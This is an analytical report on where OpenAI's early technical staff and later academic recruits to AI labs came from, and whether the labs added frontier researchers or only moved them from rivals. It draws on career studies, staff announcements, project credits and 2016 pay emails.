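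Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall among people who joined the six firms. After five years, they were publishing 57 per cent fewer papers, and 46 per cent fewer AI papers, than people who had taken tenure-track posts. However, they had become more likely to write AI papers in the most cited tenth. Jurowetzki and colleagues compared researchers who left universities with similar researchers who stayed. They found that those who left rose by about 5 percentage points in the citation rankings, but that this advantage then shrank each year and disappeared after roughly a decade.

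None of this measures frontier research directly. A researcher who stops publishing may have stopped doing original work or may be training a company's best model and keeping the methods secret. Where large models were built is better evidence of what universities could do. According to 爱范儿, university labs built about 65 per cent of large machine learning models on their own in the early 2010s and fewer than 10 per cent in the 2020s. The worked example assumed that a researcher who stayed at a university would do a fifth as much frontier research as at a lab. That figure looks too low for 2010 and may be too high for 2021.

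### Where the three labs appear in the data

None of these studies gives separate results for the safety-motivated labs. Their definitions put the labs in different places.

| Study | Coverage | OpenAI | DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akcigit and colleagues | US jobs, 2001–2021 | Industry, not an incumbent | London staff missing | Almost entirely missing |
| Miserocchi and colleagues | Careers worldwide, 2000–2023 | Industry, outside the six firms | Probably part of Alphabet from 2014 | Industry, outside the six firms |
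| Jurowetzki and colleagues | Papers worldwide, 2000–2020 | Industry | Industry | Missing |

Akcigit and colleagues count every employer other than a college or university as industry, so OpenAI counted as industry even when it was a non-profit. Jurowetzki and colleagues searched institutions' names for words that suggest a university or government agency and treated the rest as industry. American job records do not cover DeepMind's staff in London, where it has its headquarters, and those records end in 2021, the year Anthropic opened.

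The rise from 5 to 11 per cent at the six firms studied by Miserocchi and colleagues may include DeepMind's own recruits. If the career data link subsidiaries to their owners, DeepMind's staff count under Alphabet, Google's parent company. It would then be partly circular to use the rise as evidence that DeepMind's recruits would have joined a big company anyway, because hiring them contributed to the rise.

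The estimates err in the opposite direction for OpenAI, because they count an ICLR author who joined OpenAI as not having moved to a top firm, just like an author who stayed at her university. They therefore leave out some of the demand for frontier researchers, although the labs outside the six top firms were small in 2020.

People who hold two posts are also a problem for all three studies, because a professor who spends two days a week at a lab adds to frontier research without leaving academia. Before ChatGPT, labs including OpenAI, DeepMind and FAIR often let established academics keep part-time university appointments, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Professors disagree about whether this has since become rarer. In the American records, the share of academic AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9 per cent in 2001–2016 to 11.5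 per cent in 2017–2021, and these figures omit most consulting.

### What an earlier trend implies for one recruit

AI researchers were leaving universities before OpenAI opened, but the averages don't support the simplest argument for reshuffling, that the people it hired would have left anyway. Even among those who finished doctorates in 2020, 47 per cent were in academia three years later. If young academics left at the 2021 rate of 6.6 per cent every year, 71 out of 100 would still be in academia after five years. The chance of leaving jumps when people finish a degree, but a young academic who had already found a post was more likely to stay than to leave.

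Researchers who leave universities don't necessarily join the frontier. In 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, Uber set out to open a centre for self-driving cars in Pittsburgh and soon hired 40 people from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre, according to the article that CompTIA reposted. If OpenAI had hired one of those 40 instead, that person would have been leaving academia anyway, in line with the trend, but OpenAI would still have drawn in someone who would otherwise have worked on cars.

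Only 11 per cent of the 2020 graduates worked at one of the six large firms three years later, and many jobs at those firms are unrelated to frontier AI. If the labs' recruits had been typical graduates, the labs would have drawn nearly all of them into frontier work. But the labs wanted people with strong records in deep learning, and a highly cited Stanford student's chance of getting a frontier job at Google may have been well over half. The worked example depends heavily on that chance, which no study has measured for the people the labs hired.

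| Share of the 30 university recruits who would have joined a rival lab anyway | Direct gain from them | Direct gain from all 100 recruits |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the original example | 24 | 44 |
| 11% | 21 | 41 |
| 50% | 12 | 32 |
| 90% | 2 | 22 |

*These figures leave out any hiring by rivals to fill the posts that the recruits would have taken.*

Another problem with using the trend as the counterfactual is that the labs may have contributed to it. After 2015 Google was competing with OpenAI for staff, and it may have hired earlier and paid more in response. The faster exits after 2017 therefore can't show what would have happened without OpenAI. The trend up to 2015 is a safer guide, and it suggests that researchers would have kept moving into industry, but fairly gradually. For DeepMind the comparable period ends in 2010, before the image-recognition breakthrough and before Google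 Brain or FAIR existed. The industry share was already rising then, but an academic who wanted to do frontier research had far fewer companies to choose from. So the claim that recruits were leaving universities anyway is weakest for DeepMind's first staff and strongest for Anthropic's.

### Professors who moved in 2026

The job records end in 2021 and the online profiles in 2023, so the evidence on later moves comes from journalists. 爱范儿 reported that The Atlantic's rough count in 2026 found at least 80 current or former professors working at four leading AI companies. The count doesn't measure how many left universities that year, and it includes some who still held their university posts.

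Individual cases are more informative. According to 张's Chinese-language summary, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, the technology news site The Information named four academics who had joined leading AI companies by July 2026. The table also lists two others whose universities had given them leave.

| Academic | New employer | University post |
|---|---|---|
| Rahul Jain, University of Southern California | Google DeepMind | On leave |
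| Sanmi Koyejo, Stanford | Meta | Unclear whether he will keep teaching |
| Bo Li, University of Illinois | Meta | Terms not reported |
| Maissam Barkeshli | Anthropic | Terms not reported |
| Ben Levinstein, University of Illinois | Anthropic | On leave, then resigning |
| Aaron Chatterji, Duke | OpenAI | On leave |

Two of the six went to Meta, which is not one of the safety-motivated labs. Jain went to Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, so his move is hard to classify as one to a safety-motivated lab or to an industry lab. The other three joined OpenAI or Anthropic, but Chatterji is OpenAI's chief economist and Levinstein is a philosopher who works on decision theory. Counts of professors can therefore overstate how many people the labs have added to frontier research. Six reported cases are also too few to compare the labs' shares.

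Professors' reasons for leaving suggest that several employers could have hired them. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that departures had risen sharply in 2026, and the same report named access to computing power as the main attraction. His Berkeley colleague Anca Dragan said she joined DeepMind because frontier safety research required data, computing power and a budget, according to 爱范儿. Google and Meta can supply all of these. A professor who joins Anthropic mainly for its computing power could probably have found it elsewhere, although one who cares about a particular lab's research or aims might otherwise have stayed at her university. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) discusses scholars who chose not to join.

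When an academic takes leave, the university keeps their post open, which is unusually clear evidence that they could have stayed. Chatterji, for example, was on leave from Duke when he joined OpenAI, so he could have remained at Duke. He might still have left if OpenAI had not existed, since the same leave would have let him join another company.

Professors on leave sometimes also resign. Levinstein was on leave at Anthropic when Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced in March that he would give up his tenured post in the autumn. Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay in industry, because they would find it very hard to give up a company's resources and return to a university with little equipment. If he is right, counting leave as temporary will understate how many professors the labs have permanently taken from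 universities.

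## Where did OpenAI's first staff come from?

In six posts between December 2015 and January 2017, OpenAI named 45 people who had joined full-time in technical jobs, usually with a few lines about what they had done before. These posts are useful because national job records cannot separate OpenAI from thousands of other companies. Only six of the 45 came from a leading industry lab. Seventeen came from universities, five from smaller AI companies, and seventeen from software, finance or other work.

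### How the count works

OpenAI launched with nine technical founders, not counting Altman and Musk. Four more people had joined by spring 2016, according to OpenAI's *Team++*. One was Ian Goodfellow, who had invented the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Alec Radford had built a version that produced much more coherent pictures. Tim Salimans was an expert on statistical methods for similar models, and Yura Burda was a mathematician who had switched to machine learning 18 months earlier.

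Pieter Abbeel, a robotics professor who had been advising the founders, then took leave from Berkeley to join full-time, according to OpenAI's *Welcome Pieter and Shivon*. Brockman's *Team update* announced more recruits in May 2016, and OpenAI introduced Dario Amodei and others in August. The largest group appeared in OpenAI's January 2017 post, also titled *Team update*.

The count follows five rules.

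- Technical staff are researchers, engineers and the people who manage them. This leaves out advisers, an office manager and Jack Clark, a journalist who became communications director.
- Each person counts once, on joining full-time. Interns count only if they stayed.
- The category is the person's last main position before OpenAI, ignoring internships.
- A leading industry lab means Google Brain, DeepMind or FAIR. Engineers from other parts of Google or Facebook count under software.
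- Professors, postdoctoral researchers, students and new graduates all count under universities.

| Announcement | Leading industry lab | University | Other AI company | Software, finance or other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015, launch | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Spring 2016, "Team++" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2016, Abbeel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| May 2016 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| August 2016 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
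| January 2017, newcomers | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| January 2017, former interns | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **6** | **17** | **5** | **17** | **45** |
| **Share** | 13% | 38% | 11% | 38% | |

OpenAI also gave its size in January 2017 as 45, but the two figures match partly by coincidence. The posts list 47 people when Clark and the office manager are included, so at least two had probably left by then.

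Some entries are uncertain. OpenAI did not say where Salimans or the founding members Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung and Pamela Vagata had worked. Blackwell had run a robotics company, and Cheung and Vagata were software engineers, so all three count under software and other work. Salimans had run a small data-science firm, which counts here as an AI company. Ludwig Pettersson had been creative director at Stripe, but he counts as technical staff because he co-wrote OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for testing learning programs.

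None of these choices changes the overall result. Christopher Berner and Jeremy Schlatter had been engineers in other parts of Facebook and Google. Counting them as leading-lab staff would raise the number from those labs only from six to eight, or 18 per cent of the first staff.

### The recruits of January 2017

OpenAI described 15 newcomers in January 2017, a third of everyone in the table. Ten came from software and other companies, of which only Facebook and Google also ran leading AI labs.

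| Last main position | Number | Recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | 1 | Yaroslav Bulatov |
| University research | 2 | Ankur Handa (Imperial College London), Jakub Pachocki (Carnegie Mellon) |
| New graduate | 1 | Aleks Kamko (Berkeley) |
| Other AI company | 1 | Szymon Sidor (Vicarious) |
| Software or other company | 10 | Christopher Berner (Facebook), Tom Brown (Grouper), Rachel Fong (Locu), Jonathan Gray (Magic), Shariq Hashme (Gigster), Bob McGrew (Palantir), Alex Ray and Erika Reinhardt (Planet Labs), Jeremy Schlatter (Google and Mailgun), Peter Welinder (Dropbox) |

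Ray had a degree in textile engineering and had built encrypted radios for small satellites. Brown had written the software for Grouper, a company that arranged for groups of strangers to meet. A survey of academics moving to industry would not include either of them.

Some recruits from software companies already had a background in AI. McGrew had been a doctoral candidate in Stanford's AI laboratory before he spent ten years at Palantir, a data-analysis company. Welinder had studied computer vision at Caltech, founded an AI start-up, and led teams at Dropbox, including the machine learning team. Neither had recently worked at the frontier, but a rival lab would have had less reason to overlook them than to overlook Ray.

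OpenAI wanted engineers because it was trying to build large working systems as well as publish papers. Brockman wrote on his blog that valuing research and engineering equally was a founding principle. He also wrote that he struggled to learn machine learning himself, making little progress in OpenAI's first three years before managing the change in about nine months. An engineer hired from outside AI could therefore contribute to frontier research immediately by building training systems, but would need time to become a researcher.

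By January 2017, seven former interns had also taken full-time jobs: Peter Chen, Paul Christiano, Prafulla Dhariwal, Rocky Duan, Jonathan Ho, Rein Houthooft and Catherine Olsson. All were students or recent graduates, and they made up half of the 14 people OpenAI had introduced during 2016 who started as interns or temporary collaborators. Internships let OpenAI hire people before they finished their degrees, as Musk had urged on launch day. Some of these students would probably have reached another frontier lab a few years later.

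### Employers that OpenAI did not mention

Of the six recruits from leading labs, OpenAI mentioned Google Brain in its announcements for only two, Amodei and Bulatov. Anyone relying on the announcements alone would miss the other four, including Sutskever, whose years at Google were well known.

Rafał Józefowicz was already doing frontier research before he joined OpenAI, although a reader of Brockman's post might take him for a recruit from finance. Brockman wrote that Józefowicz had started out in competitive programming and finance, and that in a year and a half of deep learning he had produced the best language model then available. He built that model at Google Brain. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) listed the lab as their affiliation three months before OpenAI announced his arrival. They tested how well models predicted text in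 a collection of about 800 million words. Their best single model improved the record score from 51.3 to 30.0, where lower is better, with a twentieth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

Brockman similarly described Marcin Andrychowicz without naming an employer, mentioning only his year in deep learning and his three gold medals in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. *Neural Random-Access Machines* (Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever, 2015), which appeared a month before OpenAI launched, lists all three at Google. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) listed him at Google DeepMind in June 2016, just after he had joined OpenAI. So he had worked at Google with Sutskever, OpenAI's future research director, and then at DeepMind. Papers do not distinguish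 employees from interns, though, and if he was a visiting student at Google and DeepMind, he belongs under universities and the leading labs' total falls to five.

### Would they have stayed in their last jobs?

If all 45 would otherwise have stayed where they were, OpenAI's direct gain would be 79 per cent of its early staff's output, compared with 44 per cent in the worked example of an invented lab. This figure keeps the example's assumptions that university researchers do a fifth as much frontier research as people at a lab and that people outside AI do none, and adds the assumption that staff at smaller AI companies also do none. If everyone from a university or a smaller AI company would instead have joined a rival lab, the gain would be 38 per cent, all of it from the 17 people who came from software, finance and other work. It would be lower still if some of those 17 would also have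 joined rivals.

Many of the university recruits would probably have moved to leading labs anyway. Andrej Karpathy was a doctoral candidate at Stanford when he became a founding member, but *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015) notes that he had already interned at Google and DeepMind. Wojciech Zaremba was finishing a doctorate at New York University and had interned at Google, Facebook and Nvidia. *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024) reports that competitors also made him offers shortly before OpenAI launched. Both men are counted here as university recruits, but they might well have taken jobs at leading labs within a year.

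Abbeel's case is different because he was an established professor on leave, who could have stayed at Berkeley and continued to lead one of the best robot-learning groups in the world. He may have been able to do only a little more at OpenAI than in his own laboratory, since robot learning in 2016 needed far less computing power than the largest language models later would.

The careers of Józefowicz and Andrychowicz also suggest that Google might have hired some of the outsiders if OpenAI had not. Both had excelled in programming contests and had been in deep learning for 18 months or less when OpenAI announced them, so Google had recently taken on people with little experience in the field. Several of OpenAI's other recruits had similar backgrounds. Filip Wolski came from high-frequency trading and had won both the Olympiad in Informatics and the main programming contest for university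 students. Pachocki had won Google's own contest, Code Jam. Google could have found these people as easily as OpenAI did, and had shown it was willing to train such recruits.

That argument is much weaker for people such as Ray, Fong and Brown. OpenAI's descriptions of them mention nothing that would have made them obvious candidates for a research lab in 2016, so without OpenAI they would more likely have stayed in software.

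### Whose work mattered later?

If the people from outside the leading labs had done only routine work, their numbers would overstate what OpenAI added to the frontier. The published credits for three of its largest projects can be used to check whether they did. OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the team video game Dota 2, beat the world champions in 2019. GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) are language models in the series behind ChatGPT.

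| Early technical recruits | Leading industry lab | University | Other AI company | Software, finance or other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 17 | 5 | 17 | 45 |
| Credited on OpenAI Five | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Credited on GPT-3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Credited on GPT-4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 12 |

Of OpenAI's 45 early recruits, 39 (87 per cent) came from outside the leading labs. Outsiders made up the same share of the early recruits credited on OpenAI Five (13 of 15), along with five of the seven credited on GPT-3 and 11 of the 12 credited on GPT-4. These numbers are too small for fine comparisons, and the credits depend on who was still at OpenAI. Abbeel, Chen and Duan, for example, left in 2017 to start a robotics company, which partly explains why so few university recruits appear. But nothing in the table suggests that the outsiders did only minor work.

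Credits also don't distinguish a project's leader from a part-time helper. Following four people from their origins to their main contributions gives a better idea of importance.

**Alec Radford** left Olin College, near Boston, without a degree in August 2014 to work on Indico, a start-up he and other students had founded in their dorm room, according to Wikipedia's *Alec Radford*. He became known in the field for his image-generating network, described in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015). He also wanted to work on text, but this needed more computing power than Indico had, and the company was turning to data-analysis software for insurers and other businesses. He compared joining OpenAI to "joining a graduate program", The Boston Globe (2023) reported.

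Radford led OpenAI's work on the first GPT model. He and his collaborators trained it on about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance and fantasy novels, according to the journalist Steven Levy, quoted in Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-3, credits Radford with first showing that language models can do "few-shot learning", which means picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

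It is hard to say what Radford would have done without OpenAI. Soumith Chintala, one of his two co-authors on the image paper, worked at FAIR, so someone at a leading lab already knew how good he was. He might have gone there instead, but a large lab might have given a little-known 22-year-old less freedom to spend two years on his own idea.

**Tom Brown** came to AI from Grouper. He had studied computational cognitive science at MIT but had to teach himself machine learning, which took six months of full-time study, according to an automated summary of an interview with him (Summify). Within months of OpenAI announcing his arrival, he had co-authored *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which showed how to train a program from people's judgments of its behaviour. He was later first author of the GPT-3 paper, one of seven people who built the model and its training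 system, and one of four who ran the main training experiments. He went on to co-found Anthropic.

Brown is the best evidence that OpenAI brought someone important to the frontier. He had no research record in machine learning, and nothing suggests that a leading lab was trying to hire him. But he had spent six months preparing for a career in AI before he joined, so he might have reached the frontier without OpenAI.

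**Jakub Pachocki** had recently finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon on the theory of optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best solution to a problem. He had helped invent the fastest known method for solving certain large systems of equations. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), he and Sidor set the research direction of OpenAI Five. They also built the first version of its training system, which showed early on how much reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, benefited from large amounts of computing power. The final program trained for ten months and then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against members of the public.

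Pachocki later led GPT-4's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. In 2024 he succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 18 core contributors to pretraining. Five of them were early recruits who had not come from a leading lab: Pachocki, Sidor, Berner, Brockman and Zaremba.

**John Schulman**, a founding member, came to OpenAI from a doctorate at Berkeley, where he was already working on reinforcement learning. In 2017 he and four colleagues published proximal policy optimisation, a method that keeps each training step from changing a program's behaviour too much. Three of the four were early recruits: Wolski from trading, Dhariwal from an undergraduate degree at MIT, and Radford from Indico. Berner and colleagues used the method for OpenAI Five after it was the first one they tried that showed any progress.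 Schulman later led reinforcement learning and alignment for GPT-4. After a short time at Anthropic, he joined a start-up run by Mira Murati (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*).

Of the four, Schulman was the most likely to have done frontier research anyway, because he was already working on a subject that DeepMind and Google were studying.

Choosing four people because they succeeded makes the outsiders look better than they were on average. Several of those who joined in January 2017, such as Fong, Kamko and Reinhardt, are not credited on any of the three projects. But the same is true of well-known recruits such as Goodfellow, the most famous of the four people in *Team++*, who returned to Google in 2017, about a year after leaving.

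Less prominent outsiders also took on central jobs. Berner, who had worked on database software at Facebook, led supercomputing for GPT-4's pretraining. Scott Gray, from the AI chip company Nervana Systems, wrote the fast low-level code used to train GPT-3. Dhariwal wrote an early version of GPT-3's code, and *GPT-4o System Card* (Hurst, Lerer and colleagues, 2024) lists him as the multimodal lead for GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images. McGrew became head of research (Sequoia Capital, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*).

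On this evidence, recruits from outside the leading labs did work that mattered at least as much as that of the famous recruits, though they did not do it alone. Amodei, who came from Google Brain, designed and led the research on GPT-3. Sutskever was an early advocate of making such models larger and advised Radford and Dhariwal, among others. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's summary of Levy's reporting, Sutskever also immediately saw how valuable the transformer would be, while Radford was still trying to build a good language model.

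Credit is hard to divide between the people OpenAI drew into frontier research and those it only moved from other employers. If Radford needed Sutskever's advice to build the first GPT, moving Sutskever from Google to OpenAI had an effect beyond his own output. He might have advised someone equally able at Google, but Google would first have had to hire that person and let them work on the same problem.

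## What other jobs could OpenAI's first researchers have taken?

On 21 February 2016, ten weeks after OpenAI's launch, Greg Brockman emailed Elon Musk for advice on what to pay new recruits. He listed what rivals were paying or offering several people whom OpenAI had hired or wanted to hire. The email became public after Musk sued, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces it. It is the best evidence of the outside offers because Brockman wrote it at the time and was discussing pay, not whether OpenAI was adding to the field. But he was probably repeating what recruits had told him, and people negotiating their pay have a reason to quote a high figure.

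### Pay at OpenAI and its rivals

OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year each. It added a 0.25 per cent share in each batch of start-ups funded by Y Combinator, the investment company that Altman ran.

On launch day, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would give everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He wrote that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering" researchers at NeurIPS, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. The following day, OpenAI raised the founders' salaries to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

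Altman was passing on a rumour, and the emails do not show whether DeepMind made the counteroffers. The only DeepMind offer for which Brockman's message gives a figure is one to John Schulman, for $250,000 a year in total. Schulman thought he could easily negotiate it up to $300,000. Brockman did not say when DeepMind made the offer. If it was one of the counteroffers, its total was less than OpenAI's new salary alone.

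Other companies were paying far more. FAIR had told Wojciech Zaremba it would pay him about $1.25 million a year, though he had no written offer. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. Facebook was paying Andrew Tulloch, whom OpenAI was trying to hire, $800,000, much of it in stock. Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash, but Brockman doubted that "anyone good" was accepting.

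How much a recruit gave up depends on the value of the Y Combinator stock. Brockman treated a 0.12 per cent share as equivalent to a $125,000 annual bonus, so the founders' 0.25 per cent would have been worth about $260,000 a year. That would make a founder's package worth roughly $535,000, more than twice DeepMind's offer to Schulman but less than half of FAIR's offer to Zaremba. Brockman admitted that the stock was hard to value, and nobody could sell it for eight years.

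OpenAI made exceptions for a few people. Brockman had planned to give Goodfellow the founders' package but asked Musk whether to offer more if Google fought to keep him. Musk told him to do "whatever it takes". Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, reported from OpenAI's tax filing that Goodfellow received more than $800,000 in 2016, although he started only in March. Ilya Sutskever received more than $1.9 million that year. Both figures include signing bonuses. OpenAI therefore roughly matched Goodfellow's pay at Google, at least in his first year.

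### Google's efforts to keep Sutskever

The $6 million a year that Google reportedly offered Sutskever comes from Wired's coverage of the 2026 trial. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) covers his testimony without mentioning the figure. Older evidence makes a very large offer believable. In February 2016, Brockman wondered what would happen if Google offered Goodfellow "the numbers they threw at Ilya". Two years later, Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down "multiple times the dollar amount I accepted at OpenAI". Six million dollars would have been about three times his 2016 pay.

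At the trial, witnesses disagreed about who had persuaded Sutskever to leave Google. Musk testified that he recruited Sutskever while Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, repeatedly tried to keep him, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk also said that Page never spoke to him again. Brockman, who described a larger role for himself, said that Sutskever would commit to leaving Google and then "waver", and finally agreed by text message just before OpenAI's launch, Local News Matters reported.

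Emails from launch day support Brockman's account of the timing. With the announcement due that afternoon, Musk asked Altman whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman replied that he "just gave his word". The judge dismissed Musk's claims after a jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case was about OpenAI's later turn to profit and did not settle who deserved credit for recruiting Sutskever. Musk and Brockman each had a reason to exaggerate his own role, yet they agreed that Sutskever had hesitated. Without OpenAI, he would almost certainly have stayed at Google.

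OpenAI was a non-profit in 2015 and had no shares to give Sutskever, so the prospect of a fortune is unlikely to explain why he left to join it, even though his stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026.

### The most likely alternatives

The table gives a judgment for eight of the 45 early technical recruits. "Confidence" refers to the alternative named in each row, not to the pay figure.

| Recruit | Last main position | Known outside offer or pay | Most likely alternative | Confidence |
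|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Google Brain | About $6 million a year from Google | Google Brain | Very high |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google Brain | $765,000 a year at Google | Google Brain | Very high |
| John Schulman | Doctoral student, Berkeley | $250,000 a year from DeepMind | DeepMind | High |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Doctoral student, New York University | About $1.25 million a year from FAIR, not in writing | FAIR or Google | High |
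| Andrej Karpathy | Doctoral student, Stanford | No figure known | A leading industry lab | Moderate |
| Pieter Abbeel | Professor, Berkeley | No figure known | Berkeley, then a start-up | Moderate |
| Alec Radford | Indico | No figure known | Indico or another start-up | Low |
| Tom Brown | Grouper | No figure known | Software, perhaps AI later | Low |

Goodfellow's alternative is the best documented, because he went back to Google after 11 months. His return shows that Google still wanted him and that he was willing to work there. It doesn't prove what he would have done in 2016 without OpenAI, because he may have gone back out of disappointment with OpenAI. The direct effect of hiring him was to move him from Google to OpenAI for 11 months.

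The count of OpenAI's first staff lists Schulman and Zaremba as university recruits, but both could have gone straight to a leading lab. If they had joined rivals and everyone else had stayed where they were, OpenAI's direct gain would fall from 79 to 76 per cent of its early staff's output. If Karpathy had also joined a rival, it would fall to 74 per cent.

Without OpenAI, Karpathy might have joined a company outside the leading labs, since he left OpenAI in 2017 to run AI at Tesla, which was developing self-driving cars. Abbeel might have started his robotics company from Berkeley without joining OpenAI.

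Tulloch is a useful comparison because OpenAI apparently failed to hire him. Brockman wrote that Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" in February 2016 but was worried about the pay cut. OpenAI's standard offer to new recruits was then a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, far below his $800,000 at Facebook. He is not among the recruits OpenAI announced by January 2017. He later co-founded Mira Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines, and left it for Meta's AI group in late 2025 (Fortune, 2026). We can't infer from one missed hire what the others would have done, but Tulloch had a career in AI without joining OpenAI in 2016.

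OpenAI's arrival may also have raised these offers. DeepMind had no reason to make counteroffers before OpenAI made its own offers, and FAIR might have offered Zaremba less if nobody else had been bidding. That affects the pay figures much more than the jobs the researchers would likely have taken otherwise. FAIR was already hiring people like Zaremba, and he would have preferred working there to unemployment or a postdoctoral post even for less than $1.25 million a year.

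### The people with no recorded offers

Brockman wrote down what Schulman, Zaremba, Goodfellow and Tulloch could earn because he worried about losing people like them to rivals. He had no such reason to list what most of the engineers could earn, so the surviving evidence comes mainly from recruits whom leading labs already wanted. Those recruits were the most likely to have done frontier research anyway.

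Figures for a rival's offer or pay are available for only four of the 45 people who joined. All four could have worked at Google, DeepMind or FAIR. We can't conclude from this that the other 41 could have done so too, or that none of them had offers. Karpathy had been an intern at Google and DeepMind, and Altman believed that DeepMind was about to bid for the entire founding team.

The tax filing has a similar bias, because the individual salaries it made public were those of stars. Sutskever, Goodfellow and Abbeel together received over $3.1 million of the roughly $7 million that OpenAI spent on salaries and benefits in 2016. Metz put the staff at 52, so the other 49 averaged about $80,000. Many had worked for only part of the year, so the average understates their annual pay. Even so, Google was clearly not offering millions to the typical staff member.

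When Altman described his original plan to Musk in May 2015, he said he thought they could get "many of the top ~50" people in the field. Had OpenAI hired only from that group, its researchers would have been much more uniform, almost all of them wanted by other labs. It did hire a few of them, and they left the clearest records. We can learn little from the plan about recruits such as Brown, whom nobody would have put on such a list.

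Even for people who had offers, the size of the offer is a poor measure of how much they would have contributed to frontier research. Google's reported offer to Sutskever was 24 times DeepMind's offer to Schulman, who later led reinforcement learning for GPT-4. DeepMind may have undervalued Schulman, or it may have paid new graduates less. Large pay differences have since become normal among established staff too. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid researchers earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues at frontier labs.

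An offer can also come from an employer that does little frontier research. Someone who accepted Apple's $550,000 offer in 2016 would have stayed in AI but might have worked on phone features. Which employer made the offer therefore matters more than the amount offered. DeepMind's $250,000 offer is better evidence that Schulman would have reached the frontier than Apple's larger offer would have been.

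### Would they have done the same work elsewhere?

A researcher can be equally productive at two labs but work on different things at each. The net-effect formula would then show no direct gain from moving her, even if one lab let her pursue an idea that the other would have rejected. Radford's work on language models is a good case because Google had invented the transformer, the design his first GPT model used.

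Google also had far more computing power than OpenAI. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, and FAIR had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600, or about 11 for each of its 55 staff, while DeepMind allotted 50 to each researcher. Sutskever was estimating competitors' resources in an email asking for more money, but the difference was too large for modest errors to matter. Radford would have had enough chips to build GPT at Google.

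Radford might still have worked on something else. According to Outlook Business' *Book Extract*, Google was using the transformer to understand text better, while Sutskever wondered what it could do if OpenAI used it to generate text. The extract also says that DeepMind staff had to go through managers to see Demis Hassabis, while anyone at OpenAI could message Altman. That may have made it easier for Radford to get support at OpenAI.

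The contrast between understanding and generating text is overstated, however, because a model that predicts the next word can also write. Rafał Józefowicz and his colleagues at Google Brain had been training such models since at least early 2016. Józefowicz then joined OpenAI, where Sutskever already was. Without OpenAI, both men would probably still have been at Google when the transformer appeared in 2017. They could have tried the same idea there with many more chips, though possibly without Radford.

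Not everyone at OpenAI supported work on language models either. Brockman testified that Musk had called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that "kids on the internet" could do better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). Brockman was a defendant and had a strong reason to make Musk look foolish. But if the story is true, Radford's project depended on supportive colleagues as well as the right employer.

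Schulman's work would probably have changed less, because he could have continued on much the same subject at DeepMind, which was also investing heavily in reinforcement learning. According to Sutskever's email, DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, which learned partly by playing against itself. It is less certain that Schulman would have invented proximal policy optimisation there, because most of his co-authors on it were other early OpenAI recruits. He might have found a similar method with different colleagues, or worked on another problem in the same field.

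Schulman therefore fits the description of a reshuffled researcher well, but Radford doesn't, because he might not have joined a rival lab and, if he had, might not have built a language model there.

### Hiring people before they were famous

Musk's launch-day advice to hire brilliant people before they finished a graduate "or even undergrad" degree made financial sense. A student with no famous result was unlikely to have an offer like Zaremba's, so OpenAI could hire her without outbidding Google. Hiring this early also explains a gap in the evidence, because people hired before rival labs notice them have no rival offers to record.

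The email shows only what Musk intended. The seven former interns who had taken full-time jobs by January 2017 are better evidence that OpenAI did recruit early.

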